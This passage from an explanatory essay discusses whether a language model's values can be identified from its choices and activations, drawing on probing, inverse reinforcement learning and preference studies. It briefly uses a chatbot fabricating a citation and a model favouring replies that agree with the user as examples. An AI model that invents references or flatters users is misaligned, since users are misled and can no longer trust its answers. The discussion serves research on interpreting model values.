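Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles that predicted the same choices, so they explicitly do not claim that their direction is unique. Leaving one source of tasks out of the training data gave a direction whose cosine with the original was only 0.71. A more important problem for identifying separate values is that the probe measures overall preference. A harmful task may score low because it is cruel, because it is illegal, or because the model was trained to refuse such requests, and the score doesn't show how much each reason contributes.

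### Preferences that do not affect effort

If a model regularly prefers one outcome to another, we might expect it to work harder for the one it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven language models. They first asked the models to choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a utility ranking for each model. The rankings were coherent and predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit.

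The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes. The percentages below exclude ties.

| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
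| Instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the top row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the rankings had at most a small effect on quality. The result for effort instructions shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect the difference. The models also did no better when the outcomes differed more in utility.

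Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives. This seems right for the tasks they tested, but weak preferences between the outcomes might be part of the reason. In three of the four kinds of outcome, even the low-ranked outcome saved some people or animals. Quality did fall when the outcome was harmful, so consequences can affect it. Developers also train models to do good work on every request, so a model might write equally well for a cause it likes and one it likes less.

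Whether a model holds a value may therefore depend on the kind of choice it faces. The rankings regularly determined which outcome the models picked, but not how well they wrote. Zhou and Ackerman mention that earlier work by Slama and colleagues found a similar pattern. Models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but results for task performance were mixed or null.

### Choices that fit several sets of weights

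Even when values clearly do affect choices, the choices may not reveal which values are responsible. Let x₁ be the honesty of a reply and x₂ its politeness, and suppose that the model's utility for the reply is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much the model cares about each value. Suppose also that every reply in the observed choices is exactly as polite as it is honest. When the model compares a reply with the scores (3, 3) to one with (1, 1), the difference in utility is

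(3w₁ + 3w₂) − (w₁ + w₂) = 2(w₁ + w₂).

This choice, like every other of its kind, depends only on the sum of the weights. If the sum is 1, the two replies differ in utility by 2. Under the usual logistic choice rule, the log-odds of choosing an option equal its advantage in utility, so the model then picks the better reply 88% of the time.

To separate the weights, the researcher needs replies in which honesty and politeness do not rise and fall together. The last column of the table gives the model a frank but rude reply, (3, 1), and a smooth but evasive one, (1, 3). The difference in utility is now 2(w₁ − w₂).

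| Weights for honesty and politeness | Chooses (3, 3) over (1, 1) | Chooses (3, 1) over (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 88% | 83% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 88% | 17% |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 88% | 98% |

The model in the last row gives politeness a negative weight, but nobody could tell from the original choices. A choice between two equally polite replies would also work, because it depends only on w₁.

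The weights also depend on which concepts the researcher starts with. In the earlier toy network, the analyst could describe the same activations by "pleasant to deal with", d₁ = x₁ + x₂, and "bluntness", d₂ = x₁ − x₂. The utility in the first row then becomes

0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ = 0.5d₁ + 0.4d₂.

A model that gives most weight to honesty in one description gives almost equal weight to pleasantness and bluntness in the other. Both descriptions predict every choice correctly, including the new one. Separating the weights therefore shows how much the model values honesty only if there is already a reason to treat honesty and politeness, rather than pleasantness and bluntness, as the separate concepts.

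### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning studies this problem for agents that act over time. The researcher observes an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, and tries to infer its reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that there are usually many. A constant reward always fits, for example, because it makes every policy optimal. They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which gives a definite answer only by adding an assumption.

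Agents that choose with some randomness reveal more, because the probabilities show how strongly they favour an action. But they don't reveal whether they value the action itself or what it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for a standard model of such agents. The rewards that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′).

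Here s is the current situation, a is the action, λ measures how random the choices are, γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step, and T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The function v gives the long-term value of each situation and can be anything, so with ten situations, ten numbers remain free even for someone who knows the policy perfectly.

For example, a model might tell the truth for its own sake or to gain the user's trust. Suppose one model gets a reward of 2 for telling the truth, while another gets no reward for that but gets 2.5 at the next step for being trusted. If γ is 0.8, telling the truth is worth 2 to the first model and 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to the second. Both tell the truth 88% of the time when λ is 1.

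If γ falls to 0.4, the first model stays at 88% but the second drops to 73%. If the user is about to leave for good, so that trust has no further use, the second model drops to 50%. Cao and colleagues proved that two different values of the discount rate γ, or two sufficiently different environments, are enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

The theorem assumes that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. The obvious way to change a language model's environment is to change the prompt, and Gilg and colleagues found that prompts can change a model's preferences. A sentence about a user leaving is much milder than an order to be cruel, but the researcher would still have to check that it didn't change the model's preferences.

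### Bad planning or different values

The methods above assume that the agent pursues its reward competently, or at least with a known kind of randomness. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy completely still has to infer both p and R.

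Many pairs fit. If a model tells the truth in every situation, all of these explain its behaviour:

- It values truth and plans well.
- It values falsehood and always picks the action that serves this value worst.
- It values nothing, and its planner produces true statements whatever the reward.

Any pair of a planner p and a reward R has an opposite pair that produces the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R). One new kind of choice was enough to settle the weights for honesty and politeness, but more observations cannot help here because the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

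Preferring simpler pairs does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs. The pair that values nothing is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any other pair also has to imply. They conjecture that a sensible account of a human is longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail. The results are limited to what they call reasonable programming languages, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest.

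They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions not drawn from the observations about what counts as a value or a mistake. People make such assumptions about one another all the time. If a friend misses a train, we assume they wanted to catch it.

A chatbot that cites a nonexistent paper may put little weight on honesty, or it may value honesty but remember references poorly. Its output can be the same in both cases.

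### How far activations help

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, whereas a researcher with access to a network can also see how it arrives at a choice. This access should help explain the chatbot's false citation. If the network represented the paper as nonexistent while writing the citation, bad memory is a poor explanation. But a probe has to detect the model's own belief, and unsupervised probes for truth have sometimes found a character's opinion instead.

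Steering activations can also help to separate the weights, because it provides a comparison missing from the observed choices. If the network stores honesty and politeness along known directions, a researcher can raise the honesty of one reply by one unit without changing its politeness, then measure the rise in the log-odds of choosing that reply, which equals w₁ in the example.

This measurement is inaccurate if the direction is impure. If the honesty vector also contains 0.4 units of politeness, the log-odds rise by w₁ + 0.4w₂. For the model with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the researcher would therefore estimate the weight on honesty as 0.46 instead of 0.1. And if honesty and politeness always occur together in the available texts, the researcher may be unable to distinguish the two directions, for the same reason that the weights could not be identified from the choices. Steering may also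 create a combination that never occurred in training, and the network's response to it may not match its ordinary behaviour.

The strange planners are harder to exclude. A network that computes a score for each option and picks the highest can equally be described as computing a cost and picking the lowest. Even the best grade of identifiability leaves the sign of a coordinate open, so it cannot be used to decide between these descriptions. Labels can establish which end of the honesty direction means "honest", but calling the score a preference relies on the convention that agents usually pick what they prefer. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though few people would reject it. The planner that ignores its reward is easier to argue against, because changing the preference score in Gemma changed the choice, which is strong evidence that the model used the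 score to choose.

This argument also requires limits on how researchers interpret the activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted nonlinear maps can perfectly align a network with any algorithm that solves its task, which would include one that values falsehood and plans badly.

Researchers could agree on how a network works and still disagree about which values it holds. Suppose a model scores replies for honesty and politeness, and a later layer adds a bonus to any reply that agrees with the user. Researchers can measure the bonus and predict when it will outweigh honesty, but some would say the model values agreement, and others that it values honesty and has a bias towards agreeing. If a held value is one that regularly shapes choices, agreement qualifies. That definition is enough for predicting what the model will do, but someone who wants to correct the model's mistakes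 while preserving its values must also decide whether the bonus is a mistake. They might call it a bias if it disappears when the model has more time to reason, or if the model rejects it when asked, but these two tests could give different results.
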